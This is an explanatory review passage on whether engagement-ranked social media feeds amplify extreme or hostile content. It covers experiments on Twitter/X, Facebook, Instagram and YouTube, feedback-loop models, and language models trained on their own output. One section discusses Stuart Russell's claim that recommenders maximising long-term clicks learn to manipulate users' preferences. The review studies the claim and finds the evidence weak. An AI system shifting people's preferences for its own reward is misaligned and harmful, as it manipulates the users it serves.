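Zuckerberg's claim is plausible and comes from someone with access to Facebook's data, but the note illustrates it with a sketched curve and gives no figures. The claim is also about how close a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, which cover nudity and graphic violence as well as hate speech. A revealing photo can be close to the limit without being political. A polite proposal to outlaw private cars is politically radical but far from the limit, so the penalty wouldn't affect it.

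## Do engagement-ranked feeds show more extreme content?

If people engage more with content close to the limit of what a platform allows, as Zuckerberg claimed in his note, a feed ranked by predicted engagement should contain more of it than a feed that ignores engagement. On Twitter and X, researchers have found that ranked feeds are modestly angrier and more hostile than chronological ones. On Facebook, the ranked feed contained more uncivil posts, but fewer political posts and fewer untrustworthy ones. There is weaker evidence that ranked feeds affect what users believe.

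### Anger and hostility on Twitter

Milli and colleagues collected the ranked tweets with a browser extension that hid the feed from participants while it ran, and simultaneously requested the latest tweets through Twitter's developer interface. The 806 participants then rated the tweets from both lists, mixed together in random order. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared on both lists. The supplement to the preprint gives the average ratings.

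| Readers' rating | Latest tweets | Ranked tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, 0 to 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | 1.13 | 1.44 |
| Share hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Distance from the political centre, 0 to 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Wants to see such tweets, −1 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 |

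The ranked feed had about one more hostile tweet in every 32. Milli and colleagues report this as an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, using the standard deviation of users' feed averages. Single tweets vary much more than those averages, so the same difference is only 0.11 standard deviations when measured across single tweets.

The result for distance from the centre is harder to interpret because non-political tweets count as zero. If five in every 100 tweets changed from non-political to moderately left-wing or right-wing, the average would rise by 0.05. That would account for the whole observed increase without any far-left or far-right tweets. The anger result is more informative because the political tweets were themselves angrier.

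GPT-4's ratings of the same tweets agreed in direction with the readers' ratings. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, but the rise in partisanship and hostility appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

### A feed based on stated preferences

Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each participant from the roughly 20 tweets that person had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

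This small pool already included Twitter's top ten, so both feeds contain the ten highest-scoring tweets from the same pool, ranked by different scores. That makes this comparison the study's best evidence about the effect of the score. The feed based on stated preferences was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, so selecting the highest-scoring tweets can't fully explain the anger in Twitter's feed.

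But the new score had its own bias. It reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. The feed became less hostile towards the reader's own side but stayed about as hostile towards the other side. This resembles the earlier example of a score that peaks at the user's own position. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

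A real platform might get different results. Twitter chose about half of the tweets in the pool for their predicted engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. The experiment also used people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict.

### Which accounts gained

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to ask whose tweets the ranking favoured. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of them saw each account.

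Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. Most of the other large gains went to commentators and entertainment accounts, including the right-wing activist Jack Posobiec, who went from 31 feeds to 63. The Associated Press fell from 52 feeds to 12. The chronological collection included about twice as many accounts as the ranked one, which may explain some of the losses, so the gains are better evidence of the ranking's effect.

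Right-leaning accounts gained reach even in Democrats' feeds. To find out why, Efstratiou and colleagues used a language model to identify tweets that stirred up conflict, and compared 2,667 accounts. Accounts that posted more of these tweets gained reach, as did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted. With these and other differences held constant, leaning right brought no further advantage, and accounts that posted more about politics lost reach.

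Provocation and political content therefore had opposite effects in this analysis. But the two were correlated (0.61), so a typical political account was subject to both effects. The agitation label is also rough, since a single researcher checked it on 200 tweets. Musk's attention wasn't randomised either, so he may have replied to some accounts because the algorithm had already made them prominent.

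Efstratiou and colleagues describe a much larger experiment from before Musk bought Twitter, in which Huszár and colleagues (2022), a team from Twitter and several universities, studied about two million users. Twitter's ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources, but the team found no evidence that it favoured extreme groups.

### Popular posts and political activists on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023. Some participants installed an extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their ranked and their chronological feeds, which yielded about 268,000 posts from each type of feed.

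The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the ranked one. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found a similar pattern, with ranking cutting the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88%. These figures somewhat exaggerate how strongly the system selected for popularity, because likes are partly a result of ranking. A post that more people see can collect more likes.

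The political differences between the feeds were much smaller. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. Posts by political activists made up 21.5% of the chronological feed and 27.3% of the ranked one, with higher shares for activists on both sides.

A weak correlation between the score and political content may explain why the ranked feed's posts were much more popular than the chronological feed's but only slightly more conservative. Judging by the quartiles, the median number of likes was about one standard deviation higher in the ranked feed, measured on a logarithmic scale. The share of conservative posts was only about 0.07 standard deviations higher. If we use likes as a stand-in for the score, the correlation formula gives a correlation of less than 0.1 between the score and conservative content.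 This estimate is crude because the ranked feed also included posts from accounts that the user didn't follow.

Gauthier and colleagues classified posts as liberal or conservative but didn't measure how far the posts were from the centre. Activists may well be further from the centre than news outlets, so the shift towards activists suggests, but doesn't establish, that the content was more extreme.

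### Mixed results on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to keep their usual ranked feed or get a chronological one for three months.

The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43% but increased political posts by 15.2% and posts from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%. That feed also showed people more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. On Instagram, the chronological feed increased political posts by 4.8% and posts from untrustworthy sources by 22.1%, and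 it didn't reduce uncivil posts.

Meta's ranking rewarded engagement but also penalised some content. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, it ranked sources lower if they repeatedly shared misinformation, and the chronological feed removed that penalty. This explains how the ranked feed could have more incivility but less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. It also means the experiment didn't test ranking by engagement alone.

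Meta also changed the ranked feed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report that Meta introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, some meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using separate data from Facebook, they found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views after election day.

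In the experiment, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout, the gap without them would have been about 22%. If they applied only from election day, covering the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the gap without them would have been about 32%. These estimates are rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the exact dates of most measures aren't public. On either estimate, Facebook's ordinary ranking reduced the share of untrustworthy content, but by less than 40.9%.

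Another experiment in the same project changed which posts were available to rank instead of how they were ranked. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Platformer reports that those users also saw more uncivil content. The available posts can therefore matter as much as the ranking method.

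### Results by kind of content

The table gives the amplification ratio for each kind of content relative to the chronological feed. The figures for Facebook and Instagram assume that the published average shares describe the ranked feed.

| Content | Chronological | Ranked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, uncivil posts | 1.8% | 3.2% | 1.75 |
| Twitter, tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 1.36 |
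| X, posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| X, conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| X, political posts of any kind | 46.5% | 50.2% | 1.08 |
| Facebook, political posts | 15.6% | 13.5% | 0.87 |
| Instagram, untrustworthy sources | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.82 |
| Facebook, untrustworthy sources | 4.4% | 2.6% | 0.59 |
| X, posts by news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |

Hostile and uncivil content increased the most, plausibly because people reply to it and both companies gave replies or comments a large weight. Political content increased on X but decreased on Facebook, so ranking doesn't always favour political posts. Content from untrustworthy sources decreased on both of Meta's platforms, where the ranking penalised some of those sources.

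None of the rows measures distance from the political centre. The closest evidence is Milli and colleagues' partisanship score and the finding that Facebook's ranked feed had a smaller share of posts from moderate friends. Both suggest that ranking moved feeds away from the centre, but neither shows that users saw more from the far left or far right.

A large ratio can still mean a small change in what people see. Uncivil posts increased the most, but a Facebook user reading 100 posts would find about three uncivil ones in the ranked feed and two in the chronological feed.

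### YouTube and users' own choices

The main question about YouTube has been whether recommendations lead people to extreme channels or people find those channels themselves. Milli and colleagues summarise the later research as showing that users often reach such channels through external links and subscriptions. An extreme video in someone's viewing history is therefore weak evidence that YouTube recommended it.

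Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used "counterfactual bots" to separate what users choose from what the system offers. As Efstratiou and colleagues describe it, the method compares pairs of bots, in which one behaves like a real user and the other follows recommendations at random.

If 20% of the videos the first bot watched were highly partisan, compared with 12% for the second, the user's choices would have added eight percentage points to what the recommendations alone delivered. If the figures were reversed, the recommendations would have been more partisan than the user's own choices. The first bot's figure alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether the user's choices or the recommendations were more partisan.

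The second bot picks at random from a list that YouTube has already ranked and shortened, so this method tests the recommender as a whole. It can't show what would happen if YouTube drew that list at random from its candidates.

An earlier Twitter experiment, *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021), used automated accounts that behaved identically but started by following different news sources from across the political spectrum. Five months later, that first choice had a large effect on the bots' political surroundings and on how much low-credibility content they saw. The researchers found no evidence that bias in Twitter's news feed explained the differences.

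### Problems with the chronological baseline

A chronological feed can strongly favor frequent posters. Suppose someone follows ten accounts. One posts 20 partisan messages a day, and the other nine each post one message a day about gardening. On average, about 69% of the latest posts are partisan, although only 10% of the accounts are. A ranked feed with 30% partisan posts would have less than half the partisan share of the chronological feed, but three times the share of a feed that gave each account equal space.

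News organisations post often, which may partly explain why they are so prominent in chronological feeds. Their fall from 26.7% to 11.3% on X could therefore be partly due to the chronological baseline as well as the algorithm.

Past ranking can also change the baseline, as the simulation in *The Myth of the Algorithm* showed. Gauthier and colleagues found the same effect in real users when they switched some people from X's chronological feed to the ranked one for about seven weeks. These people began to follow more accounts of conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 9.0 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5), an increase that an audit comparing the two feeds on the last day would miss. The estimate is imprecise, but it is larger than the usual difference of about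 three points between the two feeds.

Even a perfect chronological baseline would not isolate the effect of selecting the highest-scoring posts, because a chronological feed also does this in a sense, by giving the newest post the highest score. Comparing the two feeds therefore tests a change in the score and the pool of posts much more than a change from sampling to taking the maximum.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, kept the pool of posts closer to fixed. They collected posts from accounts that 715 American X users followed and examined which of them the ranked feed promoted. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each of 19 basic values. The ranking favoured posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules, and disfavoured those expressing caring and concern for others.

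Posts from followed accounts tended to match a user's own values (average correlation 0.30), while the values that the ranking amplified tended to conflict with the user's own (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. All the posts came from accounts the users followed, so unfollowed accounts can't explain the difference.

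Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, but replies matched them much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against theirs. People may be replying to argue, and the system may then show them more posts they disagree with. But the evidence for this is thin. The analysis had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, as they did of engagement overall, there were only about 65. The study also measured values, not extremity, and a post about tradition or security can be moderate.

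The order of posts can affect which ones people choose to read, even when the posts stay the same. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people the same sets of ten Reddit posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to one of the last five places reduced the odds that people would choose to read it by about 40%, although few participants thought position had influenced them. Audits that count the first ten or 100 posts equally may therefore underestimate a difference concentrated at the top.

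None of these studies replaced the top posts with a random draw while keeping the candidates and scores fixed, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from always choosing the highest scores.

### Effects on opinions

Seeing more hostile posts doesn't necessarily make people more hostile. Milli and colleagues asked participants how each tweet made them feel about the two political sides. The ranked tweets made them feel slightly worse about their opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations). These were immediate reactions to tweets they had been asked to judge, and the feelings may not have lasted.

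Guess and colleagues found that three months with a chronological feed did not significantly change Facebook and Instagram users' positions on issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. It did reduce their time on the platforms. The chronological group spent 37% more time on them than the average American user, compared with 73% more for the group with the ranked feed.

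Switching a ranked feed off may not undo its earlier effects, so Gauthier and colleagues tested switching it both on and off. They randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the ranked one. The table shows the results for people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one.

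| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of top policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% |

An index of all the policy and news questions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation barely moved (−0.004).

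Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Reversing the change would have moved the index by about −0.12, but it moved by +0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so a small sample can't explain the missing reversal. People kept following the activists they had discovered, which may explain it. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently from those who don't. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but acknowledge that personality differences could remain.

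This result weakens the inference that the ranked feed had never influenced participants in the Facebook and Instagram study. They had already been using the feed before it was switched off, so it could have had a lasting influence on them by then. But X in 2023 was a different platform with a different owner and mix of posts, so the result there doesn't show that this happened on Facebook and Instagram.

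The shift on X was towards the right, which isn't necessarily towards the extremes, since a left-wing user who moves right gets closer to the centre. Most of the change seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, so some people probably did move away from the centre. But the study was too small to compare the groups reliably, and it didn't measure how extreme their opinions were. Affective polarisation may be hard to change in seven weeks, although an experiment that re-ranked X posts by partisan animosity did change it.

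### Separating exposure from engagement

Experiments on individuals can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulated such a change using retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022.

The model has two stages. The exposure stage determines which accounts each user sees, based on how often those accounts post and what similar users retweeted the month before. The engagement stage determines whether the user retweets what they see. Because the stages are separate, researchers can compare different feeds without changing how people react to a given account.

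The model simulates a chronological feed by showing users only accounts they retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how much each account posts. This lowered engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user per month, though engagement rose in about a third of the months. Users spread their retweets over more accounts, and audiences became less segregated. Modularity, a measure of segregation that is higher when accounts fall into groups with separate audiences, fell by an average of 0.11. Teaching people to recognise manipulation lowered engagement by a similar amount but had almost no effect on segregation. This comparison somewhat favours the chronological feed, because the teaching affected only reactions to untrustworthy sources.

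Efstratiou and colleagues found nearly the opposite on Twitter. In the chronological feed, participants who saw the same accounts were more likely to share a political leaning than in the ranked feed. The ranked feed showed Musk and other prominent accounts to people on both sides, which gave them more accounts in common. The ranked feed in the Italian model favours accounts that similar users retweet, so its design tends to separate audiences. The two studies also measure segregation differently, and the simulated values matched the real ones only moderately well (correlation of 0.61).

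Neither result shows whether the content became more extreme. People who see a wider range of accounts could still see angrier posts from each of them. The Italian model also treats the posts of politicians and news outlets as fixed, so it leaves out any change in what they write in response to a different ranking.

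## Does the effect grow when outputs feed back into the system?

When a feed ranks posts by engagement, the posts it shows get reactions, and those reactions change the scores that determine what people see next. The formulas for a single selection leave out this feedback loop because they hold the pool and the scores fixed.

Feedback can level off instead of growing without limit. Suppose that ranking raises the provocative share of views by 10 percentage points, and that each extra point attracts enough reactions to add another $g$ points in the next round. If $g$ is 0.5, the later increases are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 20 points. For an initial effect $d$ and any $g$ between 0 and 1, the total approaches

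$$d + gd + g^2d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-g}$$

If $g$ is 1 or more, the share keeps rising until something else stops it, such as a feed with no other posts left.

### A live ranking of news

D'Ignazi and colleagues built such a loop with real readers. Participants saw ten headlines about the same event, two from each position on a scale from extreme left to extreme right. They clicked on one, then said whether they would like or share it on social media. Each person did this for four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

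In the first experiment, 432 Americans saw the headlines in random order. Moving a headline up one place made a click about 9% more likely, so the top headline was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as an identical one at the bottom. People preferred articles from their own political position. Those on the extreme left said they would like or share about 50% of the articles they clicked on, and those on the extreme right about 47%, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

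The second experiment had 1,534 participants, whose clicks changed the order that later participants saw. One version of the ranking gave an article one point per click and showed everyone the same list. The other gave 101 points for a click if the reader would like or share the article, and one point if not. It also kept separate lists for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers, each based only on that group's behaviour. A reader who would like or share half of the articles they click on adds an average of 51 points per click, compared with 36 for a reader who would do so 35% of the time. Readers at the extremes therefore had about 1.4 times as much influence on the list per click.

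The table gives the average place of each kind of article, with 1 at the top.

| Article | Shared list, clicks only | Left-wing readers' list | Centrist readers' list | Right-wing readers' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

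Centrist news ranked highest in the shared list, so a popularity feedback loop can favour moderate content. In the personalised version, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, and on centrist articles 15% to 20% less often. Centrist readers' clicks didn't change significantly.

Both versions put the most popular articles first, so the selection rule can't explain the difference. It came from which actions counted towards popularity and whose actions counted. The experiment changed both together, so their separate effects have been tested only in simulations. In these, personalisation and the reward for likes and shares each made clicks more extreme. Personalisation alone had at least as large an effect as the reward alone, and it also drove left-wing and right-wing readers further apart. The simulations predicted the experiment's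 results well (correlation 0.88 across topics and versions).

The average extremity of clicks rose for all four topics, and the rise was statistically significant for all except climate change. These tests treat each click as independent, although earlier clicks influenced later ones. Grouping clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 gave the same pattern. Each topic and version had only three separate lists, too few to compare whole lists reliably.

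Participants also only said which articles they would like or share, and they often perceived extreme articles as moderate. In the simulations, extremity levelled off after 200 to 300 readers, which suggests this loop has a limit.

Feeds can also display like counts, which give popular items another way to attract clicks besides a high position. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, randomly assigned both positions and like counts to headlines. Among the 204 people who saw the counts, the top headline got 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%. The headline with the most likes got 21%, and the one with the fewest got 7.2%. An article that gains an early lead may therefore keep attracting clicks even if it moves down the list.

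### Interests that grow with exposure

Participants in the live ranking saw one list per topic, so the experiment couldn't show whether repeated exposure changes what people want. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues studied this question mathematically in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). In their simulation, a user with interest $\mu$ in an item clicks on it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. For items that reinforce interest, a click raises $\mu$ by a small step and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. At $\mu = 1$ the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest usually rises further, while at $\mu = -1$ it usually falls.

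They prove that, under mild conditions, interest in an item that keeps appearing will eventually leave any fixed range. The main condition is that interest always has some chance of rising when it is high and of falling when it is low. If interest also moves outwards on average by more than some minimum amount, and the size of each step is limited, it never comes back. "Extreme" here means very strong interest in or dislike of an item, whether it is a gardening video or a political one.

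The simulated recommender chose five of 100 items each round. Interests drifted much faster when it picked the items the user was currently most interested in than when it picked at random. But random selection still caused drift, because each item reappeared once every 20 rounds on average. In this model, the selection rule mostly affects how quickly interests become extreme.

When Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the scores, interests drifted faster than when the system always picked the highest-scoring items, because the system found items that were more habit-forming than its original top five. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items could stop it, but only if the system used them, as it did when it selected items at random but not when it always chose those with the highest interest.

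Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, considered a more realistic system that learns a user's tastes from their reactions. It represents the user by a vector $u$ and each item by a vector $x$, scores items by the dot product, and picks one by softmax sampling. They assume that people like high-scoring items slightly more than the system predicts, and low-scoring items slightly less. The system's average update is then

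$$u_{t+1} = \left(I + \sum_x c_x\, x x^{\top}\right)u_t$$

where $I$ leaves the vector unchanged and every $c_x$ is positive. If the items vary in every feature, the added terms make $u$ longer at each step, so the system never settles. With a single feature, $x = 1$ and $c_x$ fixed at 0.1, $u$ would go from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21. In the full model $c_x$ changes over time, but it stays positive at any temperature above zero. Lower temperatures made recommendations concentrate faster on items the user already liked.

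The result depends heavily on the assumption that users' tastes are always a little more extreme than the system's estimate, which makes the estimate grow more extreme as the system adjusts it to match. If tastes were fixed, the system could learn them and stop adjusting.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook with about 37,000 users in each group. If more than 25% of the videos recommended to a user over a week contained borderline nudity, the researchers cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for that user. Over three weeks, these users saw progressively fewer of the videos than the comparison group, while their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The earlier ranking had evidently shown them more borderline videos than was best even for engagement. But the experiment didn't measure whether users' tastes had changed, and results for nudity are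 a poor guide to results for political content.

### The range of available content

People also hold on to their old opinions, which can keep drift within bounds. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1. The recommender used softmax sampling with a score based on the user's past likes and watch time and on each item's popularity. After every item, a user's opinion changed to

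$$x_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,[\,wc + (1-w)x\,] + 0.1\,x_0$$

where $x$ is the current opinion, $x_0$ the original one, $c$ the item's position and $w$ the fraction of it that the user watched. Someone who starts at 0.2 and sees only content at 1 ends up at about 0.92, and goes no further.

The outcome depended on which positions the content could take. When all content was at −1 or 1, users moved strongly towards the extremes. With three to nine evenly spaced positions, opinions became more moderate, especially when one position was exactly neutral. Neutral content then went viral and drew users towards the centre. With 11 or more positions, most users found something close to their own view and hardly moved.

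Davidson and Ye also varied the softmax temperature from 0.5 down to 0.05, with 21 positions available. Lower temperatures bring selection closer to argmax. Users who started mostly near the centre became more extreme, and generally more so at lower temperatures. Their average squared opinion rose by about 69% at the lowest temperatures, from roughly 0.14 to 0.24. A population that started out divided, with an average squared opinion of about 0.27, became less extreme at every temperature.

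Some of the outward movement follows from how the model defines watch time. A user at 0.5 watches 92% of an item at 1, but only 78% of an item that matches their own position. Extreme content therefore gets a higher watch-time score even from moderate users on the same side. Neutral content always gets 50%. The finding that extreme content spreads at low temperatures depends on this assumption, and real viewers may well prefer content closer to their own views.

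### Stuart Russell's claim

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that an algorithm built to maximise clicks learns to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable. People with extreme political views are supposedly easier to predict, so the algorithm would push users towards the extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

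A system can learn this strategy only if it gets credit for later clicks. For example, one video might have a 50% chance of a click today and leave the user's tastes unchanged, so tomorrow's chance is also 50%. Another might have only a 40% chance today but change the user's tastes, raising tomorrow's chance to 80%. A system that maximises today's clicks would show the first video, but one that maximises the two-day total would show the second, which has an expected total of 1.2 clicks instead of 1.0.

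*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) makes the same distinction. Systems trained on long-term results, for example by reinforcement learning, have an incentive to manipulate preferences, while systems trained only on immediate reactions can still shift preferences as a side effect. The score in X's published code adds up predicted reactions to a single post, so it contains no explicit reward for changing the user's preferences. But companies choose between versions of their algorithms by testing them on users over weeks, and such tests could favour a version that happens to change people's tastes.

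The evidence that extreme users are more predictable is weak. In the first experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, centrists chose articles from their own position about twice as often as expected by chance, compared with about 1.5 times for people at the extremes, so centrists were easier to predict by this measure. People at the extremes liked and shared more, but that does not necessarily make them more predictable, because a yes-or-no action is hardest to predict when its probability is 50%. A company might still profit from more extreme users because they are more active, but that is a different argument from Russell's.

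*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* showed that a recommender that leads towards extreme content doesn't necessarily take users there. In its simulation, even users who started with one far-right video and then clicked at random saw the far-right share of their recommendations rise only from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. But the simulation keeps users' preferences fixed, so it can't rule out the change in preferences that Russell describes.

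The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues found that a ranked feed could change political opinions, but it didn't establish that they became more extreme or more predictable. Russell was also more cautious when asked in a World Economic Forum interview how AI drives polarisation, replying that "we actually don't know the answer", because social media companies hold the data. The claim is a reasonable warning about systems that optimise long-term engagement, but there is little evidence that it describes what feeds have already done.

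### Authors who adapt to the score

Authors respond to rankings too, which changes the pool. Suppose ten authors have posts with the same score, so each gets the top place in a feed 10% of the time. Any of them can add an insult, which raises the post's score by half a point but loses the author some goodwill. Suppose also that they value this goodwill as much as 8 percentage points of the time in the top place.

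With softmax sampling at temperature 1, the first author to add an insult would raise their chance of getting the top place from 10% to 15.5%, too small a gain to justify the insult. With argmax selection, that author would get the top place every time, and the other nine would get nothing unless they did the same. Once all ten have added an insult, each is back to a 10% chance, but every post in the pool is insulting. A researcher who compared the top post with a random one from this pool would find no amplification, even though the selection rule had caused the authors to add insults.

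The same competition can also improve posts if better writing raises the score. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models writers who can put effort into both quality and tricks such as clickbait. In the model, readers put up with tricks only if a post is good enough to make up for them, so the posts with the most tricks also tend to have the highest quality. The paper reports a similar correlation in Twitter data.

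In their model, ranking by engagement can leave readers worse off than recommending posts at random. Making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people read, because authors who use fewer tricks need less quality to keep their readers. These results show what can happen under the model's assumptions, not how often it happens on real platforms. Authors do seem to respond to scores in practice, since X has begun to label posts written to attract replies.

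### Models trained on their own output

Language models can change their own future training data in a similar way, because some of the text they write ends up online. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain the risk with photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. If two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse" and the photographs contain no further clues, argmax selection labels every new photograph "nurse", while sampling keeps the proportion at about two-thirds, as with the photographs of cooks.

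If people then add the argmax labels to the data until those labels make up 80% of it, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 93%. Switching to sampling at that point would not undo the distortion, because a later model trained on these data would still output "nurse" 93% of the time.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far this can go. In each round, $m$ new examples come from people and $k$ from the current model. If a model's outputs differ from its training data by at most $\delta$ on some measure, such as the share of toxic texts, and this gap doesn't grow as the data increase, then

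$$\text{difference from the human data} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

This is the sum $d/(1-g)$ again, with $d = \delta$ and $g$ equal to the model's share of new examples. When the model produces 80% of new examples, the total difference can reach five times the initial one. Sampling from accurately learned probabilities keeps $\delta$ small, but argmax selection may not.

Sampling at a low temperature has an effect between those of always choosing the most likely answer and sampling at temperature 1. If a model gives one of two answers 60% of the time and its developers repeatedly retrain it only on its own output at temperature 0.5, that answer's share of the output rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If half of each new training set comes from people who still split 60/40, the share levels off at 90%. At temperature 1, the share stays at 60% on average, although chance can move it in small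 samples.

To test the theory on text, Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They started with 20,000 human-written examples and added 5,000 more in each of 13 rounds, with the current model completing 80% of the new ones. Some runs used nucleus sampling and others used beam search. In a separate 16-round experiment on labelling photographs, they examined activities in which women were already the majority, and the model again labelled 80% of the new examples.

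| Measure | Human data | First model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions, nucleus sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic completions, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion, nucleus sampling | – | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per completion, beam search | – | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| People labelled as women | 70% | 90% | 97% |

Toxicity fell under beam search because the first model's completions were less toxic than the human text. Adding them to the training data made it less toxic, and later models learned from that data. By the same reasoning, toxicity could rise if the first model were more toxic than its data. But nucleus sampling started from the same gap, so the gap alone can't explain why only beam search drifted. The theoretical limit doesn't explain this either, since five times the initial gap of 8.5 percentage points would allow almost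 any level of toxicity.

Beam search had a much clearer effect on repetition. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks because the model's repetitive texts often contained long runs of them. The count more than doubled and exceeded the limit they had estimated from the first model. Greedy text loops in a similar way, but here the repetition carried over from one model to the next.

Argmax selection can be stable if its outputs already match the data. In another test, half the training photographs showed dogs, and the share the classifier labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. Taori and Hashimoto used the same idea to stabilise beam search, training GPT-2 five times as long so that it nearly memorised its examples. The final model produced only 0.8 quotation marks per completion, down from 5.7. But it was much worse at predicting new text, and its perplexity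 rose from 32 to 599.

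## Does sampling or a different score reduce the effect?

A company whose system shows too much extreme content can make it select the highest-scoring output less often, or it can change the score. Selecting the highest-scoring output less often lowers both extremity and the average score. A new score can lower extremity with little downside if it measures extremity reasonably well. Most experiments with real users have tested new scores.

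### Randomised rankings

The simplest ways to weaken selection are to raise the temperature or score fewer candidates. Picking the best of 4 drafts instead of 16 lowers a chatbot's selection pressure from 1.77 to 1.03 standard deviations.

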